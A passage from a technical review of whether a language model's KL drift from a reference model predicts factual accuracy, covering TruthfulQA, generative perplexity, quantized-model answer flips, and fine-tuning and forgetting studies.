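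Lin, Hilton and Evans suggested that larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA because they fit human text better, including the false things people often write. This explanation applies directly to reference models. They had chosen 437 of the questions partly because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could have produced the trend. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, and it wasn't used to select the questions. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions wasn't the cause.

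TruthfulQA tested likelihood as a sign of truth. For each question, it computed the probability that a model gave to each of several true and false answers, and scored the model by the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing. This shows that likelihood can fail completely where a misconception is widespread, but not that it is useless on ordinary questions, because the test questions were deliberately hard.

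The 2021 scores do not describe current models. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance on a version with two choices per question. Larger models no longer seemed to do worse, even among base models, though it was unclear whether this held when base models wrote their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the creators took as a sign that training after the base stage makes models substantially more truthful.

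Improving accuracy on such questions requires drift, because a model that is always right must have a KL divergence of at least −ln α from a base model with accuracy α.

The style of the benchmark's answers can also reveal which ones are true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators introduced the two-choice version in response, and found that models scored similarly on both. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that a classifier using only six surface features, such as length, hedging and negation, could still pick out the true answers in the new version with 68.9 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones.

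Tests of a drift measure against TruthfulQA should therefore account for the effect of style on both drift and score. Training a model to hedge more and to start more answers with "No" could change both, even if the model learned no new facts. *Judging by the Cover* provides a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 question pairs, on which the same classifier does little better than chance. Fourteen open-weight models kept nearly the same ranking on the cleaned set, so the shortcut probably didn't determine the results of most earlier comparisons.

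### Choosing the most typical text

Developers can also use a reference model's probabilities to choose between answers or to score a whole system. A common score of this kind is generative perplexity, which researchers use for diffusion language models. These models revise many tokens at once and usually can't compute the exact probability of their own text. A fixed model, typically GPT-2, scores the text they generate:

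generative perplexity = exp( average of −ln R per token )

where R is the probability that the fixed model gives to each token. Lower is better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, start from the fact that the total of −ln R over a sample has two parts on average:

average of −ln R = entropy of the generator + KL(generator‖R)

The first part of the score measures how varied the generator's output is, and the second is the generator's reverse sequence drift from the fixed model. A generator can therefore improve its score by moving closer to the fixed model or by producing less varied text. A generator that always writes the fixed model's most likely text gets the lowest possible score.

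The painter's birth year shows how this differs from drift. The table treats "other years" as one outcome and uses the original reference.

| Behavior | Average of −ln R (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference's probabilities exactly | 1.37 | 0 |
| Always answers 1912 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Always answers 1911 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

A model that always gives the wrong year has a higher average likelihood under the reference than one that reproduces the reference, but it also has more drift, because KL accounts for the lost variety. High average likelihood therefore isn't the same as low drift, and a report should make clear which of the two it gives.

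Franca and Tong showed that very bad text can get a good score. One of their generators, which needs no training, lists the 400 most common tokens in a corpus of web pages in order of frequency and repeats the list until it has 1,024 tokens. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text, and only one of twelve trained models scored lower. GPT-2 can presumably predict most of the text after the first pass through the list.

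Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each sample as a safeguard against repetitive text. The list passed that test too, scoring higher than real text (5.93 against 5.48), even though the generator produces the same sample every time. It failed on measures that compare a whole collection of samples with real text, and three of four language models acting as judges ranked it below every trained model. The study measured text quality and didn't test facts, but if nonsense can get a good score, that score doesn't show that a fluent sentence is true.

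Choosing between answers by likelihood has a similar effect on factual accuracy. Suppose a developer samples several answers to the question about the painter and keeps the one with the highest probability under the reference. If the other tokens are equally likely in both cases, we can compare the chatty wrong answer ("Certainly" with 1911), at 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.266, with the correct answer ("She" with 1912), at 0.025 × 0.30 = 0.0075. The wrong answer is about 35 times as likely, so the developer would keep it over the correct one.

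Training a model for low drift can also teach it the reference's style without much of its knowledge. Pan and colleagues tested four methods that train a model to match a copy of itself that has been given the solution. The copy's answers to math problems were shorter than the model's, and with all four methods the model's answers became shorter during training. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 percent on logic puzzles before training, 59.0 after training with Zhao and colleagues' method, and 66.0 after reinforcement learning on final answers.

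Zhao and colleagues had reported better results on mathematics. At its best point, their method raised a same-sized model's average score from 61.8 to 64.8 percent, slightly above the 64.0 percent from reinforcement learning. Matching a well-informed reference can improve accuracy, but a falling divergence doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Measuring drift only on the facts

One option is to measure drift only at the names, dates and numbers in an answer. In the painter example, this excludes all the drift at the opening word, and the averages no longer depend on how much polite text surrounds the year. The remaining drift is 0.86 nats for the wrong model and 0.80 for the right one.

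The order is now correct, but only because the reference gives 1912 slightly more probability than 1911. If those two probabilities were swapped, the wrong model would have the lower drift. Measuring a smaller part of the answer reduces the effects of style and averaging, but repeating the reference's errors still adds little drift.

Choosing the right tokens is also hard. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at positions of high divergence, yet most of its occurrences had low divergence, so context mattered more than the type of word. If a model writes that a painter was born "the year before the Titanic sank", it gives the year as 1911 without writing a date, and the decisive word is "before". In TruthfulQA, "No" at the start of an answer may look like a conversational opening when it rejects the misconception. A filter that keeps only names and numbers would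 discard both "before" and "No".

Pan and colleagues used a method that doesn't require choosing tokens. They computed each token's probability with a correct solution in the prompt, and again with incorrect solutions presented the same way. Both kinds of prompt tend to make the model more direct, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels much of the stylistic effect. This substantially reduced the difference between style tokens and mathematical ones. Adding this contrast to the method of Zhao and colleagues raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score from 76.2 to 77.2 percent on mathematics and from 61.9 to 62.8 percent on logic puzzles.

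The gains are small, but they suggest that the contrast removes some of what makes ordinary drift misleading. Researchers have tried related fixes on fine-tuned models, including correcting for filler words and measuring supported and unsupported claims separately. Unlike measuring only names and dates, the contrast can also deal with inherited errors. However, it needs a correct solution for every problem, as does any reference that is given the answer.

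## Drift and accuracy in compressed models

The case for using drift to measure quality is strongest for compressed models, because a quantized model is meant to be a drop-in replacement for its original. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so some of the drift it causes may be improvement. It is less clear, however, that people choosing between compressed copies can infer accuracy from drift.

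### Equal accuracy, different answers

The main evidence that a compressed model can drift while its accuracy stays stable is a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, then compared each copy with its 16-bit original on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stores the weights in 8 bits and does the rest of the calculation in 16, caused few flips. Removing a model's last layers had a similar effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy barely changed at first, while flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

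These counts leave out cases where one wrong answer replaces another. On multiple-choice tests, including them would raise the totals by 20 to 40 percent.

On MMLU, ranking the compressed copies by KL gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips. Dutta and colleagues averaged the forward KL over the tokens of the answer options, and this average had a Spearman correlation of 0.981 with flips. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

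Later studies found a similar link between drift and how often the most likely token changes, whether or not the change affects correctness. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, cites a result by Almeida Felicio on 802 copies of 19 language models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. *Sirius-Tiamat* found a ratio of 0.92 when it rounded its own models' weights, but when it deleted parts of a model, total variation was a poor guide to how often the token changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared real compression with random noise that produced the same KL. The noise changed the most likely token only about 14 percent more often than compression did, so KL alone gives a fair idea of how many choices will change.

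Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds steady, because people mostly use chat models to write free-form text. They had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Most compression schemes lowered the larger models' scores, by about 5 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Smaller models sometimes scored higher after compression, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. They also read the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and found that its 8-bit and 4-bit copies both treated pi as a variable, and that the 4-bit copy included books from 1954 in a list meant to start after 1980. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective, and that flips are only a warning that behavior has changed.

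### Why flips go both ways

Compression corrects almost as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones, and the corrections are harder to explain. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three.

Dutta and colleagues base their explanation on the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. Quantization slightly changes all the probabilities, and a small change can swap the top two options only if the margin is small. Models tend to have smaller margins on questions they get wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of the model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

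Suppose a model with those rates of change starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Compression changes 30 of the right answers, which all become drops, and about 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 become correct, there are 18 leapfrogs, and accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points. If half do, there are 26 leapfrogs, and accuracy falls by 0.4 points. In either case, around 50 answers have flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy has hardly changed. Dutta and colleagues report that the share of changed wrong answers that become correct is typically above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

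Margins also explain why easier tests have fewer flips. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of answers on MMLU, but only 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

### KL as a way to rank copies

The number of changed answers isn't enough to choose which copy to download. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can guide that choice, using 28 public copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They ran each copy on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool calling, plus MMLU for Devstral, and averaged the results into a composite score. They compared this score with the copy's mean KL on Wikipedia text.

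They also split each set of copies at a KL threshold, 0.064 nats per token for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, and call the region below it the "silent zone". The table gives the Spearman correlation between KL and composite score, with the number of copies in parentheses.

| Copies | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Below the threshold | +0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Above the threshold | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |

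Across all copies, a higher KL usually means a lower score. That relationship comes mainly from badly damaged copies, most of which store each weight in two or three bits. Below the threshold, where most people would choose a copy, neither correlation is statistically significant.

The result didn't depend on how the researchers measured drift. They tried 14 variants, including the median and 99th percentile of KL, longer passages, the share of positions where both models prefer the same token, and KL on responses to instructions instead of Wikipedia text. In the silent zone, no correlation was larger than 0.25 in either direction. The 14 results aren't independent, though, because all the variants used the same copies and benchmark scores.

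Several comparisons of compressed models used perplexity, the exponential of a model's cross-entropy on a text. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compared 13 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that perplexity can miss differences in performance. Three 5-bit copies had the same perplexity, 7.43, but scored 79.1, 78.5 and 75.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Perplexity is a weaker measure of drift than KL because it can stay the same when a copy raises the probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others.

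### Can drift pick out wrong answers?

An average over Wikipedia articles might be too crude, so Nikolić and colleagues also measured KL on the responses to individual programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For five near-original Qwen copies, the typical KL was 8 to 22 percent higher on problems the copy failed than on those it passed. The difference is real but too small to identify which answers are wrong.

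A further test used KL to choose between two compressed copies of a model. It paired one 3.93-bit copy with each of five others and used only the problems that exactly one copy in the pair solved, which numbered 163 to 190 per pair. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42.3 to 49.4 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In one pairing, the figure was 40.8 percent on problems that the original model had failed.

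This test is less independent of the earlier one than it looks. On Wikipedia text, the 3.93-bit copy had a KL of 0.069, at least twice that of any of the five copies it was compared with. It probably had the higher KL on most of the programming problems too. If so, the rule nearly always favored the other copy, and its success rate mostly reflects which copy was better at programming overall.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested the same idea on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy of a small Qwen model answered each question, a lower-precision copy read the same prompt, and the researchers checked whether disagreement between the two signaled a wrong answer. They evaluated each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher on it than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the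 best disagreement signal reached 0.684. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer, which measures its uncertainty and requires no second model, reached 0.682.

With a 3-bit copy, the signal reversed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the 3-bit and 8-bit copies had an AUROC of 0.410, so higher divergence went with right answers. The 3-bit copy was close to guessing, and it diverged most on questions where the 8-bit copy was most confident and most often right. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the answer options reordered detected errors better, with an AUROC of 0.732. Khan and T also found that random noise in the weights was about as informative as rounding, so the error signal does not seem specific to quantization.

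### Volume and direction

The mismatch between KL and accuracy comes down to counting. Each leapfrog adds one right answer to a copy's total and each drop removes one. Nikolić and colleagues call the total number of flips the volume, and the share of them that are leapfrogs the direction, f. There are f × volume leapfrogs and (1 − f) × volume drops, so on a test of N questions

score = reference score + volume × (2f − 1) / N.

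The identity is exact when the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the reference scores 60 percent, and each of three copies has 80 flips.

| f | Leapfrogs | Drops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48 | 32 | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 60.0% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 56 | 56.8% |

The number of flips limits the score to between 52 and 68 percent in this case, and their direction determines where in that range it falls. When f is 0.5, the number of flips doesn't affect the score, so a copy with 300 flips scores the same as one with 10.

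KL mainly measured the number of flips. In the silent zone, its correlation with that number was +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral, while its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, neither of them significant. Across all copies, the correlations with f were −0.70 and −0.86, because heavy compression causes many flips and most of them are drops. KL can therefore detect a badly damaged copy but can't rank good ones.

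The pattern varied between tests. When Qwen was allowed to reason at length on a version of GSM8K that presents the problems as images, higher KL went with a smaller share of leapfrogs and lower scores even in the silent zone. Nikolić and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that small deviations compound over a mathematical solution, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding problem.

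Chance also affects whether the score rises or falls. If each of 80 flips were equally likely to raise or lower the score, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.9 percentage points. Differences of that size between copies may therefore be due to chance, which no measure of drift could predict.

### How silent is the silent zone?

Nikolić and colleagues chose each threshold so that the correlation below it would not be significant, so the lack of a significant correlation there is partly a result of the definition. As a check, they selected copies by quality instead, keeping those that scored at least 99 percent as well as the original. The correlations were still weak, at −0.07 for 18 Qwen copies and −0.23 for 22 Devstral copies. This check avoids choosing a KL threshold, but copies with such similar scores leave little variation for KL to predict. When they accepted losses of up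 to 2.5 percent, the correlations strengthened to −0.55 and −0.47.

The samples are also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Qwen silent zone runs from −0.53 to +0.54, so the data are compatible with KL being moderately useful, useless or misleading. The researchers say they found no detectable signal, not that the correlation is exactly zero.

They also have a commercial interest, since all of them are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models. The highest composite score for Qwen belongs to a ByteShape copy. That copy has a higher KL than all but one of the other 16 in the silent zone, so a finding that KL doesn't matter there favors the company's product. Leaving out the two ByteShape copies changes the Qwen correlation from zero to about −0.28, which is still not significant. The Devstral silent zone contains no ByteShape copies, and its correlation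 was a similar −0.24. These figures suggest that KL may carry a weak signal near the original model, but not one strong enough for choosing between copies.

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) found across seven models that while accuracy is still near the original model's, it falls roughly linearly as KL rises. To decide how many bits a model needs, they measure accuracy at one point and extrapolate along this line.

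Accuracy could fall linearly with KL and still show no visible trend in the silent zone if the slope is gentle. A Devstral copy with a KL of 0.44 scored 7.6 percentage points below the average of the near-original copies. At that rate, accuracy should fall by less than half a point across the silent zone, where scores range from 69.0 to 71.1 percent. Scatter of that size would easily hide the trend. The explanation works less well for Qwen, where the same calculation gives a fall of about 1.4 points and the scores span 2.4 points.

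Helcig and colleagues also distinguish two goals that a single KL threshold would conflate. They call a compressed copy "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation that random sampling causes in the original, about 1 percent. They call it "distribution-lossless" if its next-token probabilities are practically the same as the original's, with an average total variation of at most 0.01. Their method met the accuracy goal with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, depending on the model, but needed 5 to 6 bits to preserve the probabilities. Requiring very low drift may therefore mean using more bits than are needed to preserve benchmark accuracy.

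The rounding problem in PyTorch's standard KL function is also worst for the copies closest to the original. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* found that, in one 16-bit format, the function reported 0 to 58 percent of an 8-bit copy's true KL, depending on how many rows of data each call processed.

### When accuracy rises with drift

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on drift to Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation, measured over the whole vocabulary at the end of each prompt. The researchers tested five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision. Like Dutta and colleagues, they found that large changes in a model may not show up in its accuracy. Two 4-bit copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 32.1 and 32.2 percent on MMLU, but one had four times the total variation of the other. These scores are not far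 above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so accuracy could not fall much further.

The same model's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, run against the usual expectation:

| Copy | Total variation | Flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | – | 44.3% |
| 8-bit | 0.027 | 2.3% | 44.6% |
| 6-bit | 0.040 | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| 4-bit, mixed precision | 0.059 | 10.6% | 47.3% |
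| 4-bit, uniform precision | 0.233 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 2-bit | 0.262 | 72.3% | 62.2% |

The 2-bit copy had the most drift and the highest accuracy. By the identity, 62 percent of its flips must have been leapfrogs. But its accuracy of 62.2 percent is also the score for answering "yes" to every question, and its other scores match that strategy too. It had apparently stopped telling the questions apart, and it gained accuracy because most of the correct answers are "yes". Choosing the most accurate copy would have been a mistake here, and the high drift was a useful warning.

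Other results show that drift doesn't always predict even the number of answers that change. Gemma-2B answered "yes" to every BoolQ question at every level of precision, so none of its answers flipped, even when its total variation reached 0.270. Mistral-7B flipped 78.5 percent of its answers on a test of causal reasoning with a total variation of only 0.030. The two answer options were probably almost tied on most questions, so a slight shift was enough to change the model's choice. Qamar and colleagues state that their measures show fidelity to the original model but don't establish correctness, which agrees with Nikolić and colleagues.

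### Correctness agreement

Flips count the questions on which exactly one model is right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, instead count those that both get right, and call the share of such questions correctness agreement. The two are related by

flips = original's accuracy + copy's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement,

with flips as a share of all questions. If both models score 60 percent, agreement can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, so flips can be anywhere from 80 percent to zero. Matching scores therefore say little about whether a copy gives the same answers, which is the point Dutta and colleagues made with flips.

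Correctness agreement is easy to misread because it can never exceed the accuracy of either model. The highest value in the study was 68.2 percent, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. Rababah and colleagues write that this implies a flip rate of 31.8 percent, but that figure includes questions both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8 percent and the copy 71.0 percent, so only the original was right on 12.6 percent of the questions (drops) and only the copy on 2.8 percent (leapfrogs), which makes the flip rate 15.4 percent.

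Even this corrected figure may reflect the test setup more than compression. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2 percent on ARC, compared with 81.1 percent for the original, and accuracy then stayed almost constant down to 3 bits. The 8-bit copy's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.12, compared with 6.45 for the original. When Kurt compressed the instruction-tuned version of the same model to 8 bits, perplexity rose only from 7.32 to 7.33. The most likely explanation is that Rababah and colleagues ran or scored the originals differently from the copies.

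### Evidence on factual questions

Most of this evidence concerns programming, mathematics and reasoning, not factual accuracy. Of the benchmarks Nikolić and colleagues used, MMLU comes closest to testing factual knowledge, and its results differ between their two models. For Devstral, KL correlated strongly with MMLU scores above the threshold (−0.98) and weakly below it (−0.22). Even below the threshold, though, copies with lower KL tended to have a larger share of leapfrogs (the correlation between KL and f was −0.67). Direction may therefore be easier to predict for knowledge questions than for code.

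For Qwen, copies with higher KL tended to score better on MMLU overall, with a correlation of +0.39. The copies and the uncompressed original were supposed to answer with only a letter, but they often started to reason instead, and the software marked those responses wrong. Nikolić and colleagues left these scores out of the composite because they measured adherence to the format more than knowledge. This is reasonable, but it leaves Devstral as the only usable case.

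Compression had small effects on other tests of factual questions. Dutta and colleagues found that only 2 to 4 percent of answers flipped on TriviaQA, where the large models they used scored about 80 percent. In Kurt's study, all 13 copies scored between 52.7 and 55.0 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 54.8 for the original. The most heavily compressed copy, at 3 bits, lost 9.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.7 on TruthfulQA. A 4-bit copy had the lowest TruthfulQA score, although its perplexity was much closer to the original's than the 3-bit copy's was.

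None of these studies checked the individual claims in long answers. A copy with few flips on MMLU could still write more false claims than its original, because writing a biography requires it to produce dozens of names and dates, each of which can flip, while a multiple-choice test only requires it to recognize the right option.

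## Drift and accuracy after fine-tuning

Drift from the reference model can come from lost knowledge, corrected mistakes or a new tone. In some experiments accuracy fell as drift grew, but in others the changes that moved the model away from the reference also made it more accurate.

### Facts the model already knew

The most direct evidence that drift tracks lost knowledge comes from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer factual questions from memory, such as where a person was born. The training questions covered 10 location-related topics, and the test questions covered those and 14 others.

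Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how reliably each model produced each fact. They wrote 21 sentence openings per topic, such as "[name] was born in", and had the original model complete each one 10 times. They sorted the facts into five groups by the share of correct completions, from zero to more than 75 percent. Then they trained separate models on facts from each group, using different numbers of examples.

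The two Llama 3 models were most accurate after fine-tuning on 240 examples. With 1,920 examples, accuracy was up to 14 percent lower and depended heavily on which facts the examples contained. The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B after 1,920 examples, tested on the training topics. The last column averages all five groups of test facts equally.

| How often the original model completed the training facts correctly | Accuracy on mastered facts (over 75%) | Average over all groups |
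|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% | 84.2% | 52.7% |
| 25–50% | 90.7% | 57.5% |
| 50–75% | 91.7% | 55.2% |
| Over 75% | 93.2% | 53.9% |

Ye and colleagues then asked whether KL could explain the losses. They computed the reverse KL between each fine-tuned model and the original at the first token of the answer. The original's most likely token there was often a filler word such as "the", while the fine-tuned models began with the answer itself. This difference in style would have obscured any difference in knowledge, so they took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens, looked up the same ten in the original, and rescaled both sets of probabilities to sum to one before computing the KL.

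Suppose the original model gives "the" a probability of 0.60, "France" 0.36 and "Spain" 0.04. One fine-tuned model cuts "the" to 0.001 but keeps France nine times as likely as Spain. Its ordinary KL is 0.91 nats, all of it due to the change in the filler word's probability. If "the" has dropped out of the top ten, the corrected KL is zero. Another model cuts "the" by the same amount but makes Spain nine times as likely as France. Its ordinary KL is 2.66 nats and its corrected KL is 1.76.

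With the correction, KL fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose again with larger sets, especially for models trained on the two least familiar groups of facts. Accuracy on mastered facts was lower when KL was higher, and the model trained on facts it had never completed correctly had both the largest shift and the lowest accuracy. Ye and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and they show the KL results only for LLaMA-3-8B.

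The corrected KL can also miss the worst losses of accuracy, because if training pushes the right answer out of the fine-tuned model's top ten, the calculation discards that answer from both models.

Ye and colleagues limited the comparison to mastered facts because the original model's answers to other questions depended too much on the wording of the prompt. This restriction also makes drift much easier to interpret. When the reference is right more than 75 percent of the time, a large change in its answer is usually for the worse, but on facts that the reference gets wrong, a model has to drift to become right. The averages in the table are consistent with this, since training on mastered facts protected mastered facts best, but training on half-known facts gave the best overall result.

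To test whether undoing the change would restore the knowledge, Ye and colleagues reset the weights that had changed most, in relative terms, to their original values. For the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, resetting 40 percent of the weights raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 55.4 percent. Much of the training had therefore done harm. But resetting 60 percent reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent, so moving a model's weights closer to the original did not reliably make it more accurate.

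### Alignment that increased hallucination

Earlier work found that unfamiliar training examples encourage hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its wrong answers about facts it had known before increased roughly linearly. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase.

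Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when their models were asked questions they couldn't answer, they tended to imitate the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. If those examples had confident, specific answers, the models learned to guess. When the researchers changed the answers to "I don't know", the models learned to decline. Training a model to decline can move it far from the reference model. In the earlier example of an unknown birthday, always declining gave a KL divergence of 4.61 nats, while always inventing a date gave only 0.01.

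*FLAME* (Sheng-Chieh Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant. In a pilot study, a model wrote less accurate biographies after fine-tuning on text generated with the help of retrieved documents than after fine-tuning on text it had generated without them, even though the retrieval-based text was more accurate. That text contained facts the model hadn't learned, so fine-tuning on it may have trained the model to state things it hadn't learned. Reinforcement learning could add to the problem, because reward models tend to give higher scores to long, detailed answers, which have more room for false claims. *FLAME* therefore trained on the model's own answers when an instruction called for facts, and rewarded factuality separately.

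These results give some reason to prefer low drift, since a model's own answers are by definition likely under that model and unfamiliar text usually isn't. However, the three studies concern the source of the training text, and none used KL to predict which answers would be false. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later factuality training methods, such as *FLAME*, often raised the share of true claims but reduced coverage, producing overly cautious models.

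### Does drift predict forgetting?

Ye and colleagues measured drift on the same facts they tested. Shenfeld and colleagues make the bolder claim in *RL's Razor* that drift on a new task predicts how much a model forgets about everything else. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had drifted less and forgotten much less.

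To run hundreds of comparisons, they built a small image task. They trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
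|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |

Forward KL explained 71 percent of the variance for the language models, compared with 96 percent for the image task. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates. Lambert's textbook quotes the image-task figure of 0.96 for this finding, but 0.71 is the better guide for anyone working with text.

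Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the drift directly. Many labelings of the digits are equally correct, because any even digit counts as a right answer for an even image. They found the fully correct labeling closest to the original network and trained on it. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a toy problem. They say they can't explain the mechanism and haven't tested the largest models. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes this "KL-forgetting law" in its theory.

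*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a looser link between KL and forgetting in other experiments with language models. It compared the same two kinds of training on Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning again drifted less and forgot less, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. The KL values span three orders of magnitude, which can distort an ordinary correlation, but the rank correlation across the 18 published results is almost the same, at 0.54. KL separated the two kinds of training better than it ranked models within one of them. Among the 12 supervised runs alone, the rank correlation is 0.36. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a KL of 3.0, while another lost 3.0 points with a KL of 25.0.

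In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues and also trained it on science questions. But their reinforcement learning model had a larger KL from the original than the supervised one and still kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept more of the original's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the circuit it used for the task, about 68 percent compared with 52. The study measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and tested only one model, so it doesn't refute *RL's Razor* outright. It does show that whether KL tracks forgetting can depend on the choice of prompts.

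Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's skills while leaving most of its knowledge intact. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-following models on news-style articles about invented events and on biomedical documents. After training on the news, the models lost 8 to 15 points on a test of following instructions and also got worse at mathematics and coding. Their scores on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro barely changed. The more a skill had improved in the models' earlier assistant training, the more it declined, with a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pushed the models away from their instruction-tuned checkpoints and back toward their base versions.

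The same study found that a KL penalty did little to prevent these losses, but other studies had more success. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a strong penalty almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning of the new task. A penalty one-tenth as strong, combined with general text resembling the original training data, cut forgetting more than sevenfold with no loss of learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that holding the model's predictions steady on old text worked better than training on that text again. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the strength of the penalty and the text it covers. The text matters because a low KL on the new documents doesn't guarantee a low KL on other text.

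### Becoming more accurate by moving

All of these studies treat the original model as the standard. Factuality training aims to improve on it.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) reduced hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with a two-part system. The first part is a monitor made of probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. It finds factual claims in a long answer and flags those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. The second part is reinforcement learning, which uses other probes to reward good retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results.

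The whole system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. That total has three components:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims | 13 |

Only the first component measures what training did to the model's ordinary answers. The original model, which had no training and so no drift, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent when the researchers attached the monitor and inserted its corrections. A KL computed on ordinary answers would therefore not reflect most of the improvement.

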